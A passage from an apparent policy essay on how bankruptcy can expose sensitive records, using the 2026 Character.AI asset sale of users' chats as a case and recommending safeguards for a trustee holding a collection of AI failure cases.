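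Closing a collection takes money, and a body that runs out of money may lose control of its records. For example, Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell substantially all its assets free of other people's claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included its users' chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters, and that the chats came with the users' profiles and IP addresses.

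Users had reason to expect better. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a Justice Department filing that quotes the chatbot telling users it would share nothing without their permission. But the privacy policy, which the company had updated on 1 July while looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was bought. According to Constantin, the policy also contained the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

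Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the first bid for the platform and its data, offering $10 million. The company was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the deal needed a court order to transfer the chats without asking users again, and that the privacy promises would end when the sale closed. A privacy analyst had told Smalley in October that the old policy would bind any buyer, so even specialists may have expected more protection than the draft contract gave.

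Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The court also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*).

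The same bidder won the auction with more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company disputes that the deal is a sale to a data buyer, since Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories. The company will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. This improves on the first deal, and the objections probably helped. But the announcement offers adults no chance to refuse before their chats are transferred. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

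Character.AI is one of several such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Collateralizing PII* (2025) calls customer information a core asset in the bankruptcies of consumer companies and cites the genetic testing firm 23andMe as an example. In August 2026, Google won an auction for what the bankrupt Spirit Airlines called its "Deidentified Data", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A collection of failure cases could also attract bidders, because suppliers would want to see the hidden tests and some employers would want to see the names.

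A trustee's founding document should forbid any sale of the records and name the body that will receive them. That may not be enough, because a bankruptcy judge has to consider the creditors, and once a company has filed for bankruptcy, its managers can't simply destroy things that creditors might want. The trustee should therefore stop taking routine cases and begin deleting names when its reserves fall below six months of running costs, while it still has the authority and money to do so.
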